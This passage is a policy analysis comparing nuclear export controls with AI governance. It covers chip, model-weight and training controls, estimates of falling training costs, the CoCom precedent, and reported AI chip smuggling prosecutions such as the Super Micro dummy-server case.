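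Kemp told MIT News that North Korea's programme appeared to be growing less dependent on foreign technology. For a few critical processes, it could already work at a scale that would allow rapid expansion. For others, the researchers found only laboratory results and could not tell whether factories had adopted them. Kemp said no single finding meant much, but many related findings at about the same time suggested a growing capability.

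American analysts had relied largely on counting North Korea's imports, but a fall in purchases could mean that local factories had taken over. Many policymakers had assumed that the country was too backward to do advanced engineering itself, so they could mistake fewer purchases for slower progress. Imports had been useful earlier, when purchases of centrifuge-related materials and visits to Pakistan made analysts suspect an enrichment programme. But the analysts could not confirm it, and in the end North Korea revealed a plant itself. Kemp suspected that there were others that outsiders had not found.

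Other countries have hidden home-grown programmes for longer. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only about 34 years later, after the Soviet collapse. Libya's programme went unnoticed for about 16 years, and American intelligence eventually learned much of what it knew through Libya's dealings with Khan. Khan sold his customers poor designs, and because intelligence agencies were watching him, dealing with him also exposed their programmes. Controls that persuade a buyer to avoid suppliers like Khan can make its programme both slower and harder to find.

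North Korea's missiles also improved greatly under one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history. Salisbury nevertheless concluded that governments should do more to counter the illicit trade in missile technology. That makes sense if North Korea still needs some foreign parts, but governments need to know which ones, and they can't tell from import records alone.

### How much time, and for whom

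Export controls have done least to slow industrial states with capable engineers. Such a state could design a basic centrifuge in two or three years with little imported equipment, and most that did stopped short of a bomb for political reasons. Libya, however, could not have built a plant without foreign suppliers, so interrupting their supplies could delay it indefinitely.

The controls mattered most for countries that had some industry and trained people but still wanted foreign parts. They may have delayed Iran by several years, though probably by less than the gap of about eight years between its record and Pakistan's. They also forced Iran's buyers to deal with brokers and sellers whom intelligence agencies could watch. Those gains shrink as a country learns to make its own parts, and it keeps that knowledge when a new government takes over the negotiations. Other governments therefore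 have the best chance of using the delay early, while the programme still depends on imports and its leaders have less to give up.

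## Is AI enough like nuclear technology for the lessons to apply?

Nuclear weapons are now the dominant comparison for AI in policy debates, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). Critics usually respond by listing differences between the two technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found the comparison useful even where the differences are large, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Applying that idea requires first working out why the nuclear policies succeeded when they did.

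### What the nuclear tools depended on

Seizures worked against physical goods. Officers could take centrifuge casings off the cargo ship BBC China, but nobody could be sure of recovering every copy of the warhead drawings. Stopping the sale of an item was also easier when few companies made it, because officials could warn them all.

Officials also had to tell illicit from lawful use, which they could do best by comparing orders for different goods. They had time to do this because nuclear programmes developed slowly. Iran, for example, took about fifteen years to get from its first efforts to a plant.

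Controls stayed effective only while the buyer had no easy substitute. Libya could not make steel rotors or find another supplier, whereas North Korea learned to make many parts itself. Good evidence helped only when a government was willing to act on it. In the 1980s, for example, Washington left Khan's European suppliers alone because it needed Pakistan.

### Chips, weights and training efforts

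The table below applies these conditions to AI. Many of its entries rest on *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which analyzes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and on figures from *Trends in AI* (2026) and other work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private.

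| Condition | Chips | Model weights | Training effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical item to seize | Yes: customs officers can hold a crate of processors | No: the weights of a leading open model are a file of about one terabyte | Partly: the site is physical, but the result is a file |
| Few makers | Yes: a handful of plants make nearly all advanced chips | Partly: few companies train the best models, but anyone with a copy can make another | Partly: a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which few can assemble |
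| Illicit use looks different | No: the same chip suits a hospital or a weapons laboratory | No: the same model can help with medicines or poisons | Partly: officials can estimate the size of a run more easily than its purpose |
| Long build-up | Partly: collecting thousands takes time, but each chip works on arrival | No: copying can take hours | Yes for the largest: a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build |
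| No easy substitute | Partly: buyers can link more chips of a weaker kind | No: open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months | Partly: the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| States willing to act | Partly: the United States is, its allies are less so, and China objects | Partly: governments leave most of the guarding to companies | No: no treaty limits training |

Chips come closest to the nuclear pattern, and in one respect they are easier to control than centrifuges, because a barred buyer will find it much harder to make advanced chips than to make rotors. Kemp found that engineers typically needed about two years to design a basic centrifuge, whereas Barnett points out that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. But a smuggled chip needs only a server and electricity, while a centrifuge casing is useless without a hundred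 other parts.

Model weights are more like the warhead drawings than like uranium. Once other governments know a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove it has deleted every copy. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few. Barnett therefore thinks governments would do far better to prevent such a model from being trained than to try to contain it afterwards.

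### The case against the comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both study military uses of AI, argue against nuclear models in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025). They first argue that AI has a wider range of uses. Nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also argues that no "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, so a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

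Nuclear suppliers faced a milder version of this problem with dual-use goods, which governments eventually controlled anyway. But those goods became suspicious when somebody gathered them for an enrichment plant, because such a plant is unlike any other facility. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks like one that trains a harmless model of the same size. This breadth of use therefore makes it harder to judge what a buyer is doing with its chips, but a government can still restrict who may buy them.

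Horowitz and Kahn argue next that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. They accept that chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved chips to China despite the controls, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Trained models are software, which people can copy indefinitely and companies want to distribute widely for profit.

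Nuclear controls were less tidy than this suggests. Natural uranium is common, and suppliers tried to withhold the equipment for enriching it, but Kemp believes most states could do without that equipment. The point about copying is much stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate it in the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. In addition to chip tracking, they want companies to lock down the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards that keep those models from helping attackers. These two measures lose most of their value if another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model. Gibbons quotes two experts who could find no nuclear counterpart to such a release.

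Other critics stress that private companies develop AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) notes that a 1946 US law gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related technical information. Governments continued to make the decisions about nuclear technology, and private firms had little say. In AI, as Gibbons observes, the heads of a few companies decide when to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people.

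Private companies supplied most of the goods in nuclear procurement, which weakens this objection. But a company like Leybold, the German maker of vacuum equipment, could turn away a few suspect orders and keep the rest of its business. An AI company that withholds its best model gives up the product it spent billions to make, so it will probably need more pressure than Leybold did.

Finally, Horowitz and Kahn argue that the military value of AI rises gradually with the quality of the system. With nuclear weapons, a state either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it. They conclude that export controls can only delay competitors from catching up with the country that imposes them.

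If the value of AI rises gradually, though, imperfect controls are more useful against AI than against nuclear weapons. A rival that obtains half the chips it wanted will train weaker models or run fewer copies of them, whereas a nuclear programme that gets its last missing part can build a bomb despite years of denial. This argument applies mainly to competition between armies. It fits terrorism less well, because a group that wants help with one particular pathogen needs only one copy of a model that is good enough for that purpose.

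### Denial as a way to buy time

That difference is central to *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board. Toner separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government with a frontier target focuses on whoever has the most advanced systems at the time, which need enormous clusters of chips. With a fixed-capability target, it wants to keep one dangerous ability, such as engineering smallpox, out of the wrong hands permanently. That ability may be very expensive for the leading company that first achieves it, but imitators can soon reproduce it for much less.

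Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, governments could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Toner thinks the same would happen to a permanent effort to deny terrorists AI, which is how she reads the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

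She would instead treat the gap between a company's first dangerous model and the spread of similar ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period for preparing defences. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power grid operators strengthen their computer security. She supports limited measures to lengthen the gap, including having companies delay publishing their most capable models, but warns that very fast progress could make it too short to be much use.

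Supply controls delayed nuclear programs too, and governments used that time to try to persuade Libya and Iran to stop. Nobody can negotiate like that with every group that might one day download a model, so Toner's approach is to use the time to make an attack less damaging. The two approaches are compatible, and the case for the restrictions in *Superintelligence Strategy* is stronger if they need to last only a few years.

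### How quickly the computing cost falls

How long denial delays a developer depends on how fast the computation needed to train a model of a given ability declines. If training takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, a developer who starts t years from now needs C/rᵗ operations.

Estimates of r vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. The most recent estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), pools four others into about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. But that calculation relies mainly on the cost of running models. For training, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI, the institute where Barnett works, reaches about 60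 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but marks the figure as speculative. If one Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so training GPT-5 in that time would take about 21,000 chips. By Ho's best guess, a developer could match GPT-5 with 2,100 chips after one year, 210 after two and 21 after three. At the bottom of his range, the developer would need about 5,300 chips after two years, and at the top, eight or nine.

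A real model came close to GPT-5 even sooner. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eleventh as much as OpenAI, and released its model less than six months after GPT-5. This comparison makes the lowest estimates of the yearly rate look doubtful, but one pair of models can't establish the rate, partly because OpenAI may have used more computation than it needed.

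The headline rates may still overstate what a small smuggling operation could do. Ho explains that much of the gain probably comes from better data, including text produced by stronger models, which a barred group might not have. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments, the design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. So a group with 200 chips may gain less from new methods than a company with 20,000.

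Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 49 per cent more computing power each year, so with r at 10 the cost of a given ability falls about fifteenfold a year. Epoch AI also found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though small models often do better on tests than in real use.

Nothing similar happened with uranium. Better centrifuges reduce the number of machines a plant needs, but the separative work needed to produce a given quantity of weapon-grade uranium stays the same. A control on centrifuge parts that was strict enough in 1992 was therefore still useful in 2012. But within two or three years, a limit on chips becomes much less effective at preventing the development of AI with a given level of ability, unless governments keep tightening it.

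Controls have better prospects if the goal is to keep illicit developers from reaching the frontier. The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A buyer stuck with 2,000 chips will fall further behind the leading developers each year, even as it gains abilities that only they once had.

Vermeer thinks nuclear-style governance could suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he proposes genetic engineering as the model, because researchers in that field agreed on a pause and then on common safety rules. A new leading model may meet the conditions for nuclear-style governance when a company trains it, but the same ability may be easy to obtain a few years later. Governments would then need rules like those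 for genetic engineering ready before chip controls stopped working.

Vermeer also warns against relying on controlling model weights. American export rules failed to stop the spread of encryption software, and he expects similar trouble with open models. His warning applies less to closed models, because companies that keep their weights private have a commercial reason to guard them, while the developers of free encryption programs wanted them to spread.

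### The CoCom precedent

A Cold War embargo may be a better guide to competition with China than the pursuit of A.Q. Khan's nuclear network. Between 1949 and 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to withhold advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. They wanted to preserve a military lead over a rival great power, and they restricted computers, machine tools and telecommunications equipment, all of which had civilian uses.

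Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, find that Cold War export controls probably slowed the Soviet Union but let a lot of technology through. The Pentagon official in charge of the controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. In the most notorious breach, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets milling machines that helped them make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba at first refused, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

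Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to keep the country behind. Factory managers had to meet quotas and gained little by trying new methods. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it said to use both hands and how many turns to make. China has been much better at absorbing technology. It came to dominate world trade in solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, and its largest chipmaker produced advanced chips on older machines after losing access to the newest. Chinese developers also link many weaker chips together. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of Nvidia's export-grade H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s.

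They suggest that the controls may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. That is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have built with all the chips they wanted, and having to buy three chips in place of one is a handicap. But the American lead in models is short. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The American lead in chips could be much longer and still be worth less than CoCom's lead in electronics if Chinese developers keep finding ways to manage with fewer chips.

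CoCom's list also tended to grow. By the 1980s the Pentagon was insisting on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The United States has similarly widened its chip controls several times since 2022. As training gets cheaper, weaker chips become good enough for dangerous work, which gives it another reason to widen them. But every extension costs allied companies more sales and makes their governments less willing to enforce the rules.

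CoCom tells us less about terrorist groups and small pariah states, whose position is closer to Libya's.

### Treaty rules and American rules

Nuclear controls draw authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Security Council Resolution 1540, so a customs officer in Malaysia or Turkey who stops a centrifuge part is fulfilling his own government's duty to the United Nations.

Chip controls rest mostly on American law, in particular the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that other countries make with American technology. Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025 that none of America's partners had a comparable rule. South Korean companies were reducing their sales of advanced chips to China because of American regulations, though South Korea had no such law, and Japan avoided naming China in its own restrictions. An officer in a transshipment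 port may therefore have no local law that allows them to seize a crate of Nvidia chips.

America's partners also have more trade to lose than they did under CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded a tenth of the members' total, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom met regularly, and its decisions applied to all members at once. The United States now negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese companies have used the gaps between announcements to stockpile chips and machinery.

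Washington has also made it easier to believe China's charge that the controls are meant to hold back Chinese industry. In April 2025 the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. By August it was allowing them again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. Trading away the restriction after four months will make it harder for Washington to persuade other countries that their security depends on it.

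The nuclear rules did not begin with universal consent either. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Hatz describes research that contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946 to place all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

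Controls that keep the best chips out of China look to Beijing much like the Baruch Plan. An agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists would be closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since China has as much to fear from an engineered pathogen as anyone. But tracing chips or guarding model weights against terrorists would require China's cooperation, and China is unlikely to open its data centres to a system that the United States also uses to stay ahead of it.

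## How do restricted AI chips reach barred buyers, and what has caught the smugglers?

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, sells them mostly to server builders such as Super Micro Computer and Dell, rather than directly to users. The builders usually put eight chips in one server. They may sell the server directly to a cloud company, which rents out computing power, or to a distributor. The distributor sells it to a reseller, who finds the final customer. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, Grunewald and Fist (2025) put Nvidia's market share at 80 to 95 per cent. All the smuggling they knew of involved Nvidia chips.

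The United States has required a licence to send restricted AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years it let most sellers ship them to Malaysia or Singapore without one. Smugglers therefore had little need to hide shipments leaving the factory. They could set up a believable buyer in Southeast Asia and divert the servers after delivery.

Grunewald and Fist, drawing on press reports, describe a company in eastern China that wanted 2,400 H100 chips, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it create a shell company there, with its own website and e-mail address. He also rented space in a Malaysian data centre, so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips installed. A few weeks later the chips went to China. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but exposing it may take investigators years.

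Sellers in China offer these chips fairly openly, because selling them is not illegal there. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips and servers on three Chinese websites, though some were probably fakes.

### How many chips get through

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They assumed that 38 to 150 sellers in China each moved 17 to 1,000 chips a month. They also gave a one-in-five chance to a second, larger route, in which up to ten cloud companies in Southeast Asia each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sent 40 to 99 per cent of them to China. They drew values at random from these ranges many times to produce a spread of totals.

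Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Half of the method counts sellers in China, much as the CNAS model does. The other half adds up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, discounts them for error, and scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

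Both halves have weaknesses. The first takes its seller numbers from CNAS, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks. In the second, the known cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but roughly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore company Megaspeed. No court has yet established how many chips either sent to China. Epoch AI also assumes that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, a figure it bases partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were half, the second half's estimate would fall by about half.

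Customs records are a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian order, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. A sixfold gap is unusual, although two countries' records of their trade with each other often differ. These figures cover only one route.

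C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that traces illicit networks through public records, documented much smaller amounts. It identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. They bundled the chips into larger contracts and bought through little-known companies. These findings are little help in estimating the total, but they show that some of the chips reach the kind of user the controls are aimed at.

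### The prosecutions

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five American cases. Those cases have produced some guilty pleas and judgments, and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The table lists the four largest or best described cases, and one from Taiwan. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives the figures for Tampa and Los Angeles.

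| Case | Goods | Route | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (Hao Global) | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or attempted | Singapore and Hong Kong, among others | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | 400 older A100 chips; agents stopped 50 H200s | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges brought in November 2025 |
| New York (Super Micro) | $2.5 billion of servers sold, at least $510 million of them diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one man at large |
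| Los Angeles (Earthmade Computer) | Servers worth $300 million | Kuala Lumpur | Charges brought in October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Indonesia and Japan, or direct | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

The Houston case produced what the local US attorney called the first conviction for AI diversion. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. Covering Katy reports that Hsu went to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect a batch of chips, then sent it to Singapore as "Computer Servers" and on to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, and Hsu was under arrest by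 May.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, alleging a different method. Buyers in the United States allegedly claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". When officials detained some of the goods, Yuan allegedly helped devise a story to get them released.

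### Super Micro's dummy servers

The largest case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment.

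Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in the company's name. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to Taiwan and then delivered them to the company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

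Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment says that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. It also says that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if the customer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

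The group also allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit. In December the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection, and the group brought out some of the same dummies. The day before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen and move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the customer's law firm.

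Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, and must testify if prosecutors ask him to (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, or Chang, who is still at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says it was also deceived.

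An end-use check might have exposed Sihai Cheng's gauge smuggling, but the dummy servers show how a buyer can prepare for such a visit. An auditor who only counts machines and reads stickers will pass a warehouse full of empty cases. Switching on a random sample would have exposed the dummies, as would comparing the customer's electricity use with what thousands of servers need. But servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, so finding them unplugged does not necessarily mean anything is wrong. Some engineers want the chips themselves to report their location.

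### The servers stopped in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) describes how the group allegedly got past both companies' checks. Nvidia and Super Micro require a visit to the customer's site for orders of more than eight servers. The Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee allegedly took colleagues to a data centre but hid that the supposed customer, Flying Tiger, had leased far too little space there. Super Micro then approved the sale of 130 servers with B300 chips, one of Nvidia's newest models.

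Of these, 74 allegedly reached China. Officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border, about 43 per cent of the order and a far larger share than in any other known chip case.

Breaking American export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so the prosecutors had to rely mainly on charges of forgery and breach of trust. Those charges fit this case because the defendants allegedly lied to their employers. A trader who owned his company and forged nothing might not have committed either offence. This difference in law could also complicate any attempt to extradite Steven Chang, since countries usually extradite suspects only for acts that are crimes in both.

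### Which nuclear tools have worked

In its announcements of the Houston and New York cases, the Justice Department described evidence from bank transfers, messages, false papers and, in New York, the warehouse cameras. It did not say what first alerted investigators.

Company checks raised some of the earliest suspicions. Super Micro's staff held up shipments long before the indictment. Nvidia's inspectors also became suspicious of Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, since 2023. Epoch AI cites press reports that the inspectors could account for only about 86,000. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had refused to let staff look inside some boxed servers. Nvidia's general counsel then barred further sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges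 chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

The 50,000 missing chips may not be in China. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, though Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. C4ADS found that the company has a complex ownership structure and that some of its owners may have ties to China.

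In both companies, however, the checks came only after a single customer had bought billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Insiders could also get around them, as they did at MKS, the American gauge maker whose Shanghai sales staff invented customers.

The CIA's best information on Khan came from people inside his network. American law does little to encourage insiders in the chip trade to come forward. Grunewald and Fist support a reward scheme like the one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets and pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of any penalty. They calculate that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, so an informant might earn $20 million or more. That could persuade a warehouse manager or a junior broker to report smuggling. A bill to create such a scheme reached the Senate in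 April 2025.

Official warnings have been broad. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reports. When Britain asked makers of inverters not to sell to Pakistan in 1978, it could name the buyer and the item. A request to monitor every shipment doesn't tell customs officers which buyers to look for. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went through Southeast Asia weeks after the minister spoke.

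Neither announcement mentions an undercover seller, but stings like those used against nuclear brokers should work here too, because chip smugglers advertise and need a steady supply.

Publicly known port and border stops have caught well under 1 per cent of the trade, based on Epoch AI's median estimate that 466,000 chips reached China by the end of 2025. Agents took 32 chips in Atlanta and 50 in the Tampa case, and the 56 servers in Taiwan would hold 448 chips at eight each. American authorities also seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the Houston investigation, which at $50,000 a chip would be at most about 1,000 more.

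### Why a chip seller has less reason to refuse

A pump maker such as Leybold received few suspicious orders and lost little by refusing them, but a chip seller's suspicious customers can be among its largest. Front companies also order the same servers, in the same quantities, as real cloud companies building data centres. Grunewald and Fist report that Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. That suggests how much business Nvidia might put at risk by questioning buyers more strictly, though it does not measure smuggling, because many companies are billed in Singapore for chips that go elsewhere.

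The law gives sellers little reason to investigate their customers. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, can fine a company without proving that it knew about a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to. A seller who investigates a customer and finds something odd is therefore in a worse legal position than one who never looked. In December 2024 the staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS treat a failure to investigate warning signs as a knowing violation.

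Huang's testimony shows how easily a long supply chain dilutes responsibility. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China. He said that it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" and that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Both statements may be true, in which case the law requires little of the one company that could put pressure on every link of the chain. Huang also admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

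Nvidia has something to lose from smuggling. It has said that illicit trade would be a burden on its business, and Grunewald and Fist pointed out in 2025 that widespread smuggling might lead the government to restrict sales to transit countries as well. Nvidia has most of the market, so it would bear much of the cost of new restrictions. A small reseller can ignore that risk, because it would bear almost none of the cost and keeps the whole profit from an illicit sale. After the Taiwanese investigation, Nvidia reportedly removed more than half of its approved customers in Asia, which suggests that it could have been more selective earlier.

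### Ten thousand chips as cargo

Smuggling 10,000 H100s would mean moving 1,250 servers with eight chips each. At the $400,000 per server implied by the Malaysian order, they would cost $500 million, five times what the CIA believed Khan had charged Libya. Based on the earlier estimate that 21,000 chips could train GPT-5 in 90 days, 10,000 could do it in about six months.

If a boxed server weighs 150 kilograms, the whole cargo would weigh nearly 190 tonnes. At 40 boxes to a shipping container, it would fill 31 containers, compared with five for the centrifuge parts on the BBC China.

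But a smuggler could divide the servers into 125 lots of ten and send them by air or sea through several countries. Losing one lot would cost $4 million and leave 99 per cent of the computing power intact, whereas losing one shipment of centrifuge parts could delay a whole plant.

Seizures can still make smuggling unprofitable, depending on the mark-up. If smuggled servers sell for twice what they cost, as Mills reports for those with B300 chips, a smuggler can lose half of them and break even, leaving aside bribes and shipping. At a mark-up of 10 per cent, losing one in eleven would wipe out the profit. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States, which suggests smugglers then saw hardly any risk. The higher price in 2026 may mean enforcement has begun to make smuggling riskier, but it could also reflect strong demand for a new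 chip.

Under a January 2026 rule, BIS considers licences for H200 sales to China case by case, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). This gives smugglers more reason to shift from the H200 to newer chips.

### BIS and the transit countries

BIS had a budget of $191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025. Only about $55 million of that went to enforcement, which had to cover every controlled product and every country. The White House had asked for a total budget of $313 million for the following year. The agency had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, the agency reportedly had two Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing limit what its officers can investigate inside China.

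Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers can spend more than fifteen times as much on evading the chip controls as BIS can on enforcing them. The probable profits from three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded the agency's enforcement budget for that year. One officer could not keep track of the data centres in a dozen countries, even if every operator were honest.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. This closes the simplest smuggling route. EconoTimes reports that in one Los Angeles case the export papers for Malaysia and Singapore looked valid because exports to those countries did not then need a licence. An applicant must now explain the purchase to the government before the chips leave, and a false explanation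 is evidence for a later prosecution.

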